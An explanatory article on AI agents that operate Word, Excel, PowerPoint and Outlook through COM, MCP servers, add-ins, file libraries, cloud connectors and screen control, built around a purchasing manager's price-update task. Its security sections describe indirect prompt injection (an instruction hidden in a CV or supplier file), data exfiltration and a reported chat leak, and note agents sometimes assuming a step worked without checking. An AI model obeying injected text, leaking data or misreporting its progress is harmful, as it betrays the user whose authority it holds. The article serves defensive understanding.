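# AI agents that control desktop office software: interfaces, uses and security risks

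## What does it mean to let an AI agent control office software?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and repeating until it finishes a task. An agent that controls Word, Excel, PowerPoint or Outlook on a person's own computer can rewrite paragraphs, change cells, build slides and send mail. It can call the programs' functions through the Component Object Model (COM), the Windows standard that lets programs operate each other, or through add-ins, which are extensions that run inside an office program. It can also read screenshots and simulate mouse clicks and keystrokes, which developers call computer use.

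Suppose a supplier emails a new price list to a purchasing manager. The manager tells an agent to update the cost workbook from the supplier's file, write a short report on the changes in Word, and email the report to the finance team from Outlook. A manager might plausibly delegate this dull job, but the agent needs access to three programs, a file that an outsider wrote, and the manager's email account to do it.

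### The agent loop

People in the field used the word "agent" loosely for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an operation that another program makes available to the model, with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it takes.

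The model executes nothing itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model outputs a structured request, and ordinary code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. On a desktop, the program in charge of this exchange is the host application, the AI application into which the user types. For the price list, the loop goes roughly as follows:

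1. The host application sends the model the manager's instruction and the list of available tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a request to read the supplier's file.
3. The host application has the file read and adds its contents to the conversation.
4. The model receives the whole conversation again, including its own request and the result, and outputs the next call, perhaps to write a new price into the workbook.
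5. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary text answer, refuses, or reaches a limit on length.

The model receives only a tool's description and results, not its inner workings. The results are added to the text from which the model produces its next step, so by step 4 its input contains both the supplier's words and the manager's.

A chatbot can write an email to the finance team, but it needs a tool call to send it. A wrong price in a chat answer does no harm until somebody copies it into the workbook, and that person has a chance to notice the mistake. With a tool call, the agent enters the wrong price in the workbook directly and may then base the report on it.

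### How the Model Context Protocol connects an agent to a program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets any AI application that follows it discover and call the tools of any program that also follows it, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of AI application and office program. In July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits for developers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That figure measures developers' activity, much of it automated, and doesn't show how many people connect agents to Excel.

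The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three roles, which its *Architecture overview* explains with examples. The host is the AI application. It creates a separate client to maintain its connection to each outside program. The server is the program at the other end of that connection, and it offers the tools. Despite the name, an MCP server is often a small program on the user's own machine, which the host starts and talks to locally. Microsoft calls an MCP server packaged for Windows an "agent connector", and File Explorer has one that lets agents read and modify files.

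An MCP server for Excel might offer a tool called `write_cell`. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of its tools. The entry for `write_cell` gives its name, a sentence explaining that it puts a value in one cell, and the inputs it expects: workbook, sheet, cell and value. The host application passes this list to the model. When the model outputs a request to put 14.20 in cell D7 of the cost workbook, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and those values. The server changes the cell in Excel and returns a line of text confirming this, which the host application adds to the conversation.

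Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, every such message includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. There is no opening handshake or session. A server that needs to keep track of an open workbook can return an identifier, which the model then includes in later calls.

Responsibility for security lies mostly with the host application. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which connections exist, enforces consent requirements and keeps the full conversation, while a server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. This separation keeps a badly written Excel server from reading a mail server's traffic. However, the host usually merges the tools of all its servers into one list for the model, so text that arrives through the Excel server can still influence a call to the mail server.

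### What a program inherits from the user's session

A user session begins when a person signs in to Windows and lasts until they sign out. It contains whatever is open or running under that person's account, such as documents, a mail program already connected to its mailbox, and a browser with saved logins.

When a user signs in, Windows checks the password and creates an access token, a record of the account's identity and privileges. It attaches a copy to every process that runs on the user's behalf, as Microsoft's *What Are Access Tokens?* explains, and checks that copy whenever the process tries to use a protected object such as a file. Excel and any script the manager starts carry the manager's token, and an AI application and the local MCP servers it launches normally do too. If the manager can open the payroll folder, all of these programs can open it, even though the price list has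 nothing to do with payroll.

An agent also inherits the user's logins. Outlook is already signed in, so an agent that can operate it can send mail as the manager without handling a password. In security, this is called ambient authority, meaning that a program holds permissions merely because it runs in a user's session, whether or not the task needs them. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktops for agents, lists personal files, browser cookies, access keys and connections to internal services among the things an agent commonly inherits.

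The same paper measures the excess. On application tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer work, an unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls (the basic requests a program can make of the operating system) and over 100,000 files. The tasks used about a quarter of the system calls and a minute share of the files. They included browser and coding work, so the proportions for Office may differ, but an agent that updates one workbook needs far fewer than 100,000 files. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes more generally that once a capable model is deployed with the ability to alter local files and send messages, it acts with someone's authority.

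Windows can restrict programs more tightly. A program in an AppContainer, a restricted environment for apps, can use only the resources specifically granted to it, but new desktop apps built from Microsoft's standard template start with full trust. In the preview documented in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent had its own account and session, separate from the user's, but the setting was off by default.

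### Chatbots and cloud-based agents

A chatbot that reads uploaded files can do much less than an agent. The manager picks the file, the model produces text, and the manager decides what to do with it. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) says that a successful attack on a simple chat app might, at worst, make the model break its rules or leak remembered data, whereas with MCP it could let the attacker run code on the machine.

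Few chat products are still that simple, though. Many can draw on past conversations and open web pages. In July 2026, Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* described how Ayush Paul had got the ordinary Claude chat to reveal a user's name, home city and employer to a hostile website. Anthropic has since blocked that method.

A purely cloud-based agent runs its tools on the provider's servers and works on files the user has uploaded or accounts the user has linked. It cannot reach the open windows, local folders or saved logins on the user's own computer, but access to a linked mailbox is enough for it to do serious harm.

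Some agents work both on remote servers and on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes an agent for office work whose sessions run in an isolated environment on the company's servers. When a task needs a local file, the browser or the computer itself, Cowork reaches it through a desktop app that the user keeps open. Where an agent's tool calls take effect is therefore a better test of whether it is a desktop agent than where its model runs. Anthropic cautions that the isolation protects the computer but does not change what Claude can read or do with the access a user has granted.

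### Indirect prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The supplier's price list may contain text that neither the manager nor the supplier wrote. Indirect prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that the agent obeys as if its user had written it. Microsoft calls it a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the attack when the usual assumption was that only the user addressed the model, and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. The attacker only needs a way to place text where the model is likely to read it, and does not need access to the victim's computer.

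*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, corrects a comparison that many security professionals make. In one of its examples, recruitment software uses a model to score CVs, and one CV contains an instruction to approve the candidate. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database never executes what a visitor typed. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one. Developers can mark outside content as data or train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, and both measures help. But David C thinks they may never be a complete cure,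 so designers should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit the damage from successful attacks.

In the worst case, the attacker can then do anything the agent's tools allow. For the purchasing manager, this means a stranger could read the manager's files, edit the cost workbook and send mail in the manager's name.

One use of those tools is exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) defines, in words taken from a US government standard, as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that together make it easy:

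- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

The purchasing job has all three by design, since the cost workbook is private, the price list comes from outside, and Outlook sends mail. Outlook alone could supply all three, because a mailbox also holds private correspondence and accepts messages from anyone. Information can also leave through a request to a web address, an image that loads from a website or a link that the user clicks. Willison particularly worries that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product, but nobody reviews the combination of tools that a user puts together.

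His remedy is to remove one of the three capabilities, usually the ability to send data out, because an agent that cannot read private data or outside content is not much use. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which uses fixed rules to restrict outbound network requests and reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The manager could do something similar by having the agent leave the report as a draft for a person to send, provided the agent had no other way to send data out.

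People now disagree about whether such a sacrifice is always necessary. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation of its newest models in Claude Code, its programming agent. With an automated check on the agent's actions, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for that product, but wants more independent confirmation. His doubt seems fair, since attackers can keep inventing scenarios after an evaluation ends, and the tests covered programming agents, not agents that work in Outlook and Excel.

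### Data, credentials and integrity

The trifecta models theft, which is only part of what can go wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of Lockdown Mode that injected text could still affect the accuracy of an answer. Three things are at stake when an agent operates office software.

The most obvious risk is to data, which includes the cost workbook, the mailbox, and any other file the session can open. An agent can expose this data without an attacker's help, for instance by attaching the full workbook when the manager meant to send only the report.

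Credentials are the passwords, cookies and access tokens that programs use to prove who the user is. Access tokens here are sign-in keys for online services, not the Windows record of the same name. A stolen credential can keep working from another computer after the agent's task is over, and may give access to systems that the agent never touched. In its 2025 account of MCP on Windows, Microsoft listed credential leaks from agents with full user privileges among the threats it had to plan for.

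Integrity means that files and systems stay correct and that nobody changes them without authority. If text in the price list led the agent to change a supplier's bank details or overwrite last year's costs, a defence that monitored only outgoing traffic would miss it, because no information would leave the company. The model can also do the same damage by mistake. It may misread a column or overwrite the wrong sheet, and the finance team then receives a tidy report with the wrong totals.

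## How does an agent call an office program's own functions?

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent has read the supplier's price list and now has to enter 14.20 in cell D7 of the cost workbook and save the file. It can do this in five ways without using the mouse or keyboard. It can control Excel through COM on Windows or Apple events on a Mac, work from an add-in inside Excel, rewrite the file with a software library while Excel is closed, or edit a workbook stored in Microsoft's cloud. These methods differ in whose login the agent uses, who has to approve the edit, and what else the agent could do with the same access.

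### COM on Windows

Through COM, which is decades old, each office program offers an object model, the set of objects and operations that other programs can use. Excel's model starts with an application object, which contains workbooks, which contain worksheets, which contain cells. To get the first object, a program needs the name of its class. According to *COM (Common Object Model)*, part of the manual for the Racket programming language, this name has two forms: a CLSID, which is a 16-byte identifier, and a ProgID, which is a readable name. Excel's ProgID is `Excel.Application`.

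With a local MCP server that uses COM, the edit goes roughly like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call with the workbook, sheet, cell and value, and the host application passes it to the server.
2. The server asks Windows for Excel's application object. Excel starts, unless it is already running.
3. The server asks Excel for the workbook, then the sheet, then cell D7, and sets the cell's value to 14.20.
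4. Excel recalculates the formulas that depend on D7, as it would if the manager had typed the number.
5. The server calls the workbook's save operation, and Excel writes the file.

The server runs in the manager's session, so Excel opens and saves the workbook with the manager's permissions. Neither Windows nor Excel shows a permission prompt for an ordinary cell edit, so the manager sees one only if the host application shows it before running a tool. Microsoft's *Considerations for server-side Automation of Office*, a warning to developers who want to run Office on servers, states that Office does not authenticate incoming requests.

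Outlook works the same way. *Outlook MCP Server*, a listing on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, describes a server that reads and sends mail through the Outlook profile already on the machine. According to the listing, the server needs no registration with Microsoft's login service and no cloud credentials. This saves the user some work, but it also means no administrator has to approve the connection.

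COM automation is awkward when nobody is at the computer. Office programs are designed for a user who is present, so when something unexpected happens they open a dialog box and wait for an answer. If nobody responds, the program hangs, which is one reason Microsoft neither recommends nor supports unattended automation of Office. *PowerPoint MCP*, an open-source project on PyPI that controls a running copy of PowerPoint, retries for up to 15 seconds while a dialog is open. A user can also set it to press Escape automatically, though that could cancel a dialog the user was still filling in. COM therefore works best when the user is signed in at an ordinary desktop, which is also where the agent inherits the most access.

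Sharing a live program also causes some smaller problems. In PowerPoint, the user and the agent share one undo list, so the user's Ctrl+Z can reverse the agent's last change. The PowerPoint server also keeps a single active presentation for all conversations, and Claude Desktop sends every conversation through the same server. When two conversations involve different decks, each call has to name its file. If that file isn't open, the server returns an error, which is much safer than editing whichever deck is in front.

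### Rehberger's server for any COM object

In 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, built an MCP server that could in principle operate any COM object on a Windows machine, including those in Office. He explains in *Hosting COM Servers with an MCP Server*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that MCP had reminded him of COM. Both let one program use another through a published interface without knowing its inner workings, suit scripting and connections to outside tools, and can work locally or across a network. COM also lets a program discover an object's functions at run time. Rehberger reasoned that an agent should need only an object's CLSID or ProgID to start and use it.

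He had a prototype after a few hours of AI-assisted programming and some intense manual debugging. It has no tool for writing a cell or sending an email. Instead, the model gets a few generic operations:

- create an object from its name;
- get or set one of the object's properties;
- invoke one of its methods, which are the actions it can perform;
- ask for another of the object's interfaces;
- list the COM servers now running under the MCP server.

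With these tools, changing D7 takes a series of calls. The model creates Excel's application object, gets its collection of workbooks, invokes the method that opens the cost workbook, gets the sheet and the cell, sets the cell's value, and invokes the save method.

Rehberger's main difficulty was in the middle of that chain. When the model calls Excel to get its workbooks, Excel returns another COM object, and the next call has to act on that object. But a COM object exists in a running program's memory and the model receives only text, so the MCP server has to keep the object and give the model a way to refer to it. Rehberger had not anticipated this problem before testing, and he described his solution as working but "probably a bit hacky". He called the problem a corner case, but it is routine in Office because nearly every step from the application down to a cell returns a new object.

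Once Rehberger had connected the server to Claude, the model could create, open, edit and save Excel files, then open Outlook and send them by email. He also had Claude speak through Windows' speech object and, at the end, start Internet Explorer. He found the method appealing because it is precise, since an agent that calls functions doesn't have to find and click the right button.

The same openness worried him, because Windows offers COM objects that can start other programs and handle files, and a server that creates any object on request will create those too. He added what he called a basic mitigation, an allow list of CLSIDs and ProgIDs, so that the server creates only the objects on the list. (Microsoft's App Control for Business has a comparable control for whole organisations, a built-in list of the COM objects that Windows accepts.) Claude also showed an Allow/Deny prompt before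 each use of a custom tool, though the user could switch off the prompt for individual tools.

An allow list of objects is still a coarse control. The purchasing job needs both Excel and Outlook, and once Outlook is on the list, the agent can read old correspondence and write to strangers as easily as it can email the finance team. Rehberger noted that the list could be extended to particular interfaces and methods. That would help, but somebody would have to decide which of Outlook's many methods the job requires. He presented the server as a way to learn about MCP and its risks, and didn't intend it for serious production use.

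### Apple events on macOS

On a Mac, one program can send commands to another as Apple events. The PowerPoint server uses them to offer Mac users the same 157 tools it provides through COM on Windows. An Excel server built the same way would turn the model's tool call into an event that specifies the workbook, the cell and the new value. Excel would look up the command in its scripting dictionary, the list of commands it accepts from other programs, and change cell D7. A second event would make Excel save the workbook.

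macOS asks for permission where Windows does not. The first tool call raises an automation prompt, and the user has to allow control of the office program once. This consent belongs to the application that launched the server, such as Claude or Terminal, according to the developer's notes on PyPI. When the manager clicks "allow", then, the AI application gains lasting control of Excel, and macOS won't ask again about D7 or any other cell. Another MCP server started by the same application should benefit from the same consent.

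Some tasks need much broader permissions. Since macOS 14, the system has kept other apps out of PowerPoint's own folder, which pictures, templates and exports have to pass through. Tools that handle these files need the launching application to have Full Disk Access, which covers far more than one presentation. A user could end up granting this access just to add an icon to a slide.

The scripting dictionary also has gaps, and ten of the PowerPoint tools do not work on a Mac with the dictionary alone. The developer reduced that number to three by loading a small add-in into PowerPoint, which runs the Windows version of the code there. While the add-in is loaded, other programs with permission to control PowerPoint can also use it, but they cannot use it to run macros. The developer also advises users to save early, after seeing PowerPoint close every open document and exit when a system prompt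 appeared while a script was running.

### Add-ins and the Office JavaScript interface

A modern Office add-in is a web page that runs beside the document. On the desktop, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and security for Office Add-ins*, the page runs in a browser component in its own process, and the Office runtime translates the page's JavaScript calls into native ones. The older kind, built on COM, runs only on Windows, while web add-ins also work on Macs and in Office's browser versions.

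Claude for Excel is an add-in of the newer kind. The manager installs it from Microsoft's marketplace, opens its pane in Excel and signs in with a Claude account. When the model outputs the request to change D7, the add-in's code passes the new value to the Office runtime, and Excel changes the cell. D7 already contains the old price, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, Claude warns users before it overwrites existing data. After the change, the manager can check the cell and save the workbook as usual.

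The Claude account gives access to the model, but Excel makes the change in a workbook that the manager has already opened with a Microsoft login or from the local disk. Office shows a permission prompt before it runs an unfamiliar add-in that came with a document, and Claude requests confirmation before an operation it flags as risky, such as a formula that fetches outside data.

The add-in's developer has to declare in advance how much access to the document the add-in needs. Microsoft's guide to these permissions lists five levels, from a restricted one with almost no access to the content to full read and write access. An add-in that only inserts text can have write access without read access. But one that uses Excel's own objects, such as worksheets and ranges, needs the highest level, and no level limits an add-in to a single column.

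Even so, this reaches much less than COM does. According to Anthropic's support page, Claude for Excel can access only the open workbook and cannot run macros. But the user can connect other data sources and carry one conversation across Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Anthropic also tells people to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets, which would rule out the supplier's price list.

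Add-ins can leave a good record in the document. Claude highlights the cells it changes and adds explanatory comments, and the user can turn on a "Claude Log" tab that lists its actions. However, the add-in's activity doesn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs for enterprise customers, although a separate compliance service, now in public beta, covers it.

### Libraries that edit the file directly

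An agent can change an Excel file without using Excel. A modern Office file is a package of XML documents, structured text that any program can read. A library such as openpyxl opens the package, finds the right sheet, replaces the number in cell D7, and saves the file. Microsoft recommends this approach for services that handle documents with no user present, because Office doesn't have to be installed and no dialog box can stall the service.

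The server again has the manager's permissions. Excel isn't running, so only the host application can show the user a prompt.

However, most libraries don't do Excel's calculations. The file stores each formula's last result beside the formula. After the edit, D7 contains 14.20, but a total that depends on it may keep its old value until Excel opens the file and recalculates. If the agent copies the total into the Word report before then, the finance team may receive last month's total with this month's prices.

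Developers who use COM emphasize another risk, that a library may damage the file. NuGet's *Sbroenne.ExcelMcp.McpServer 1.8.30*, the listing for an Excel server in a repository of Microsoft-oriented packages, advertises "zero risk of file corruption" because Excel itself writes the file. Excel handles its own format best, but the promise is too strong, and it covers only the format, so an undamaged workbook can still contain the wrong price.

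### Cloud connectors to Microsoft 365

If the cost workbook is in OneDrive or SharePoint, an agent can change it without using the manager's computer. Microsoft Graph, the web interface to Microsoft 365 data, accepts requests to update a range of cells. The model's tool call goes to a connector, which sends the request with an access token, and Microsoft's servers change cell D7. Microsoft allows this request only on behalf of a signed-in user, and the app needs permission to read and write that user's files.

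In a persistent session, Microsoft's servers save every change to the workbook. According to Microsoft, in a non-persistent session they change only a temporary copy, so an agent could read the new price back from D7 while the real file still held the old one.

Scalekit, which sells login software for agents, points out that Microsoft Graph offers no way to change an individual paragraph in a Word document, so the agent has to download the document, edit it with a code library and upload the result.

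Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector takes this second approach even for workbooks, because its tool for changing an existing file replaces all of the file's content. To update cell D7, Claude has to produce a complete new version of the workbook, so any mistake it makes on another sheet is saved too.

The connector requires more formal consent than any local route. A company administrator must approve it once for everybody, and on business plans an owner of the Claude account must also enable it. The manager then signs in, and Claude can reach only what the manager could already open. By default, Claude asks for confirmation before it sends mail or changes the calendar. Anthropic's security guide doesn't list file changes among the actions that need confirmation by default, but administrators can require approval for them too. In "Automatically approve" mode, Claude can send even an email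 without asking, unless an automated check flags it or the organisation requires approval.

Because the requests come from Anthropic's servers, some of the access controls at the manager's company don't work as intended. A rule that permits logins only from the office network blocks the connector for every employee until an administrator makes an exception for Anthropic's addresses. A rule that requires a managed device checks the device the manager used when connecting, which may not be the device the manager is using now.

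The connector, however, leaves the best central record. Every request to Graph appears in the organisation's Microsoft 365 audit log with the time, user, operation and file. Emails that Claude sends carry a header that identifies them as an agent's work, but file changes have no such tag. The connector also doesn't allow attachments, so it couldn't email the cost workbook as Rehberger's server could. Even if an administrator blocks the connector for safety, a local COM server can still operate the same mailbox through Outlook without the administrator's consent.

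### Generic tools and narrow tools

Whichever route they use, developers must decide how much a single tool can do. A narrow tool performs one fixed operation, such as "replace this clause as a tracked change". That example comes from NuGet's *OfficeAgent.Mcp 0.4.0*, the listing for a small open-source server that edits Word and PowerPoint files, but not Excel files, without using Office.

Suppose the manager wants a contract's payment terms changed from 30 days to 45. The OfficeAgent server first returns a map of the document. It then searches for the clause and returns an anchor, which records the clause's location and the text expected there. Next it checks the proposed edit and previews it without writing anything. Finally it applies the edit as a tracked change, which a person can accept or reject in Word. If somebody has altered the clause in the meantime, the anchor no longer matches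 and the edit fails. When a plan contains several edits, the server applies all of them or none. A user can confine the server to one folder, and it cannot create new documents unless the user enables this.

The drawback is that the agent can do only what the developer foresaw. OfficeAgent can't check whether the new clause pushes a signature onto the next page, because it doesn't lay out pages. It also can't send the contract to anyone, which is an advantage in this case.

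A generic server, by contrast, doesn't need a separate tool for each function. Rehberger's server covered email, speech and Internet Explorer with three or four operations, but nobody had considered beforehand whether an agent should use any of those functions. *OfficeMCP*, a COM server for Office on PyPI, goes further with a tool that runs any Python code the model writes.

Generic tools are also cheaper to run, which encourages developers to use them. Every request to the model includes the tool descriptions, and those of the PowerPoint server's 157 tools take up about 112,000 tokens, a large part of what many models can take in at once. The server therefore lists only three tools by default, one to look up the others and two to run them, and these take up about 700 tokens. When the developer had Claude Code build the same 12-slide deck both ways, the three-tool version cost a third less.

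Host applications let users approve or block tools by name, but with only three tools, users can no longer use those settings to allow reading a slide while blocking deleting one. Rehberger's design has a worse version of this problem because a single tool for invoking methods both saves workbooks and sends email. A manager who gets tired of confirming saves and turns off the prompt also turns it off for emails. The PowerPoint server has a setting that restores the full list of tools for users who want to control each one.

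Some developers group related operations into fewer tools. The Excel server on NuGet offers 225 named operations through 25 tools, so the model has less to read than with 225 separate tools, and the user can still tell charts from macros. But the grouping limits what the user can approve separately, because one tool covers all six macro operations, including both managing and running macros.

Microsoft has moved towards generic tools in its cloud service. In November 2025 it announced separate MCP servers for products such as Teams and SharePoint. It now keeps these only for compatibility, according to the software company Runlayer, and recommends a single server called Work IQ. Work IQ has ten fixed tools that act on paths, so the same tool can read messages at one path and calendar events at another. Microsoft limits what agents can do through policies for each path and method, so an organisation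 could let agents read mail but not send it.

That seems a good compromise when every request passes through a service that an administrator controls. A COM server on the manager's laptop has no such checkpoint unless its developer builds one.

### The five routes compared

The entries for traces below leave out the host application's own conversation history, which may also record the tool calls.

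| Route | Reach | Precision | Office program needed? | Traces left for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COM on Windows | Any COM object the server permits, including Outlook and its mailbox | Single cells, paragraphs or messages, with live recalculation | Yes, in a signed-in session | The changed document, plus a log if the server keeps one |
| Apple events on macOS | Programs the user has allowed the launching application to control | Single objects, where the scripting dictionary covers them | Yes | The changed document, plus a log if the server keeps one |
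| Office add-in | The open document, plus any data sources the user connects | Single cells or passages, with live recalculation | Yes, on the desktop or in a browser | In Claude for Excel, highlighted cells, comments and an optional log tab |
| File library | Files the server's account can open, or one folder if the server enforces it | Single cells or passages, usually without recalculation or page layout | No | Tracked changes in Word, if the server uses them |
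| Cloud connector | Microsoft 365 content the user can open, within the permissions granted | Single cells through Graph, whole files through Anthropic's connector | No | Microsoft 365 audit log and a header on sent mail, but no tag on file changes |

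## How does an agent work an office program through the screen?

An agent can also change cell D7 much as the manager would, by clicking it and typing 14.20. It works from pictures of the screen, so Excel doesn't have to provide any functions for it. This became practical in October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could return the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this, as Willison noted at the time, so they could not reliably specify where to click.

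### The screenshot loop

Computer use follows the ordinary agent loop, with tools for the mouse, keyboard and screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, lists 17 of them, including tools to take a screenshot, click, drag, scroll, type, press a key combination and wait. The price change goes roughly like this:

1. The host application captures the screen, shrinks the picture if it exceeds the model's size limit, and sends it to the model with the manager's instruction.
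2. The model finds D7 in the picture and outputs a click at that point, given in pixels from the left and top edges.
3. The host application converts the position to the scale of the real screen and clicks there.
4. The model outputs the text 14.20, then the Enter key, then Ctrl+S, and the host application sends these keystrokes.
5. The host application takes a new screenshot. The model checks whether the price has changed and either continues or stops.

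Taking a new screenshot after every action is slow, so Claude can return a short sequence of actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The host application runs them in order and skips the rest if one fails. Even so, Anthropic recommends computer use for jobs where speed isn't critical. Each screenshot also adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens to the conversation, whereas a COM server can confirm an edit in a line of text.

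Long before they had language models, companies automated on-screen work with robotic process automation, which follows fixed rules to find each button or field. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) says these rules break when the interface changes, and that agents which interpret the screen will adapt. A model can find a button that has moved, but it may also choose a different button from one day to the next, which a fixed script would not do.

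### Accessibility trees

A model given a screenshot has to work out from the image which shapes are buttons. Windows can supply this information directly through UI Automation, an interface that lets one program read and operate another's controls. Microsoft created it for screen readers, which describe the screen to blind users, and for automated software tests.

UI Automation arranges the controls in a tree. The desktop is at the root, application windows come below it, and each window contains its own menus, buttons and lists. For Excel's save button, an agent might receive the role "button", the name "Save" and a position on the screen. Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview* notes that the full tree may have thousands of elements, so Windows builds parts of it only when a program requests them.

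An office program's developers have to expose its controls for them to appear in the tree. Microsoft's *Using UI Automation for Automated Testing* lists Word and Excel among the programs that expose their controls. An old ordering system with custom-drawn buttons may expose very little, so the agent has to rely on the picture of the screen.

macOS has a similar accessibility interface. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to its programming agent Codex, the user grants Screen Recording permission so that the agent can see a program and Accessibility permission so that it can click and type. The second permission is broad. Apple's *Mac User Guide* warns that apps with this access can also get at the user's contacts, calendar and other information.

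Many products combine the two methods. According to GitHub (2026), the computer-use feature in GitHub Copilot, another programming agent, reads both the content a program makes accessible and the program's appearance on screen. Vellum's *Skills Reference*, the documentation for an AI assistant, tells its agent to refer to controls by their identifiers and to use screenshot coordinates for any control the tree doesn't list.

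Microsoft combines several ways to read and control the screen in its MCP server for Windows 365 for Agents, a service that gives an agent a Windows PC in the cloud to use instead of the user's own. The *Windows 365 for Agents MCP server reference* describes tools for the mouse, keyboard, screenshots, clipboard, windows, shell commands and Python code. Another tool returns the UI Automation tree of the window in front, with each element's role, name, value and coordinates. By default, this tool stops after three levels or 500 elements, so a control deep inside a complicated Excel window may be missing until the agent requests more.

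An agent can also search for a control by name. The server returns the control's coordinates, and the agent clicks there, so it doesn't have to guess which shape is the save button. But the desktop click takes only a position, a mouse button and a number of clicks, so it misses if the window moves first. By contrast, before clicking an element from a saved description of a web page, the server's browser tools check that nothing covers the element, and they reject the description if the browser has moved to another page.

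### Where the cell edit can go wrong

To edit cell D7 through the screen, an agent clicks on a point, and the edit is correct only if D7 of the right workbook is at that point when the click arrives. A COM call doesn't depend on screen position because it specifies the workbook, sheet and cell.

Cells are small and look alike, so the simplest error is to click D6 or E7 instead of D7. When the host application shrinks a screenshot of a large display, fine detail is lost. If the application then doesn't convert the coordinates back, every click lands off in the same direction. Claude can zoom in on part of the screen to read small text, but Anthropic still lists spreadsheets among the tool's limitations and warns that complex operations may take several attempts. Using the keyboard is often safer. In Excel, the agent can go straight to a cell by typing D7 into the Name Box, the small field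 beside the formula bar, and pressing Enter.

Keystrokes go to whichever window has the keyboard focus. If the manager clicks into an Outlook draft just after the agent has clicked D7, the new price ends up in the email. Two similar workbooks, such as this year's costs and last year's, could also confuse the agent. Microsoft's server can bring a window to the front by matching part of its title, but the agent must supply enough of the title to tell the files apart. OpenAI advises users to cancel the task if Codex starts working in the wrong window, which requires someone to be watching.

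Unexpected dialogs can also cause errors. Excel may ask whether to update links to other files just as the agent starts typing, and the Enter key meant for the cell may press the dialog's default button before the model has received a screenshot of it. An agent that takes a screenshot first can read the dialog and respond to it. If the agent were controlling Excel over COM instead, the same dialog might hang the program.

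The screenshot may also be out of date. A large workbook may still be loading when the agent clicks, or a colleague may insert a row in a shared workbook and push the old price down to D8. Accessibility trees don't remove this problem. CODE Magazine's *Creating UI Automation Client Applications*, an older article for programmers, describes how hard it is to keep a test script synchronized with a list that changes by itself. Vellum's assistant partly guards against this by requiring every action on its virtual desktop to include the identifier of the latest screenshot. The agent can't act on an older screenshot, but the screen can still change after the latest one is taken.

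Most of these mistakes produce no error message. After a click or some typing, the host application only has to reply "OK", which confirms that it sent the input, not that D7 changed. The rule that a sequence stops at the first failure doesn't help when the agent clicks D6 instead of D7, because the click itself succeeded. The next screenshot should show the mistake, but Anthropic admits that Claude sometimes assumes a step worked without checking. It suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after each step, which seems well worth the extra time for a cost workbook.

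### How current products choose a route

Anthropic added desktop control to Claude for Mac users on 24 March 2026 and for Windows users by 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Claude uses the screen only when it has nothing better. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the order:

1. A connector, such as the one for Microsoft 365, if one is available.
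2. A browser, either the one built into the Claude app or the user's own Chrome.
3. The screen.

According to Anthropic, reading messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while clicking through Slack itself takes much longer and goes wrong more often. For the purchasing job, Claude would therefore normally use the Microsoft 365 connector if it could, and operate the screen for a program that has no connector, such as an in-house ordering program.

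On macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows without taking over the user's pointer or keyboard, and it generally waits if the user is typing. This should make misplaced keystrokes less likely. Claude asks before it first takes over the full screen in a session, but users who prefer to let it do so can choose "Full control" in the settings. The feature is in beta and available only on individual plans, not yet on Team or Enterprise plans.

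OpenAI's version began in Codex. On the Mac, it used separate cursors to work in several programs at once without bringing them to the front (MacStories, *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*). *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on Windows it worked in the foreground, so the agent occupied the desktop while the user followed along from a phone or another computer. In July 2026, OpenAI merged Codex and ChatGPT into one desktop app for Mac and Windows, according to news reports collected in *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026).

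In that app, the user can choose the route by typing @ and picking a plugin for desktop programs, the built-in browser or Chrome. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* includes the example of finding over-budget categories in a spreadsheet in Numbers, Apple's equivalent of Excel. Much like Anthropic, OpenAI's Codex guide advises preferring a dedicated plugin or MCP server where the program has one.

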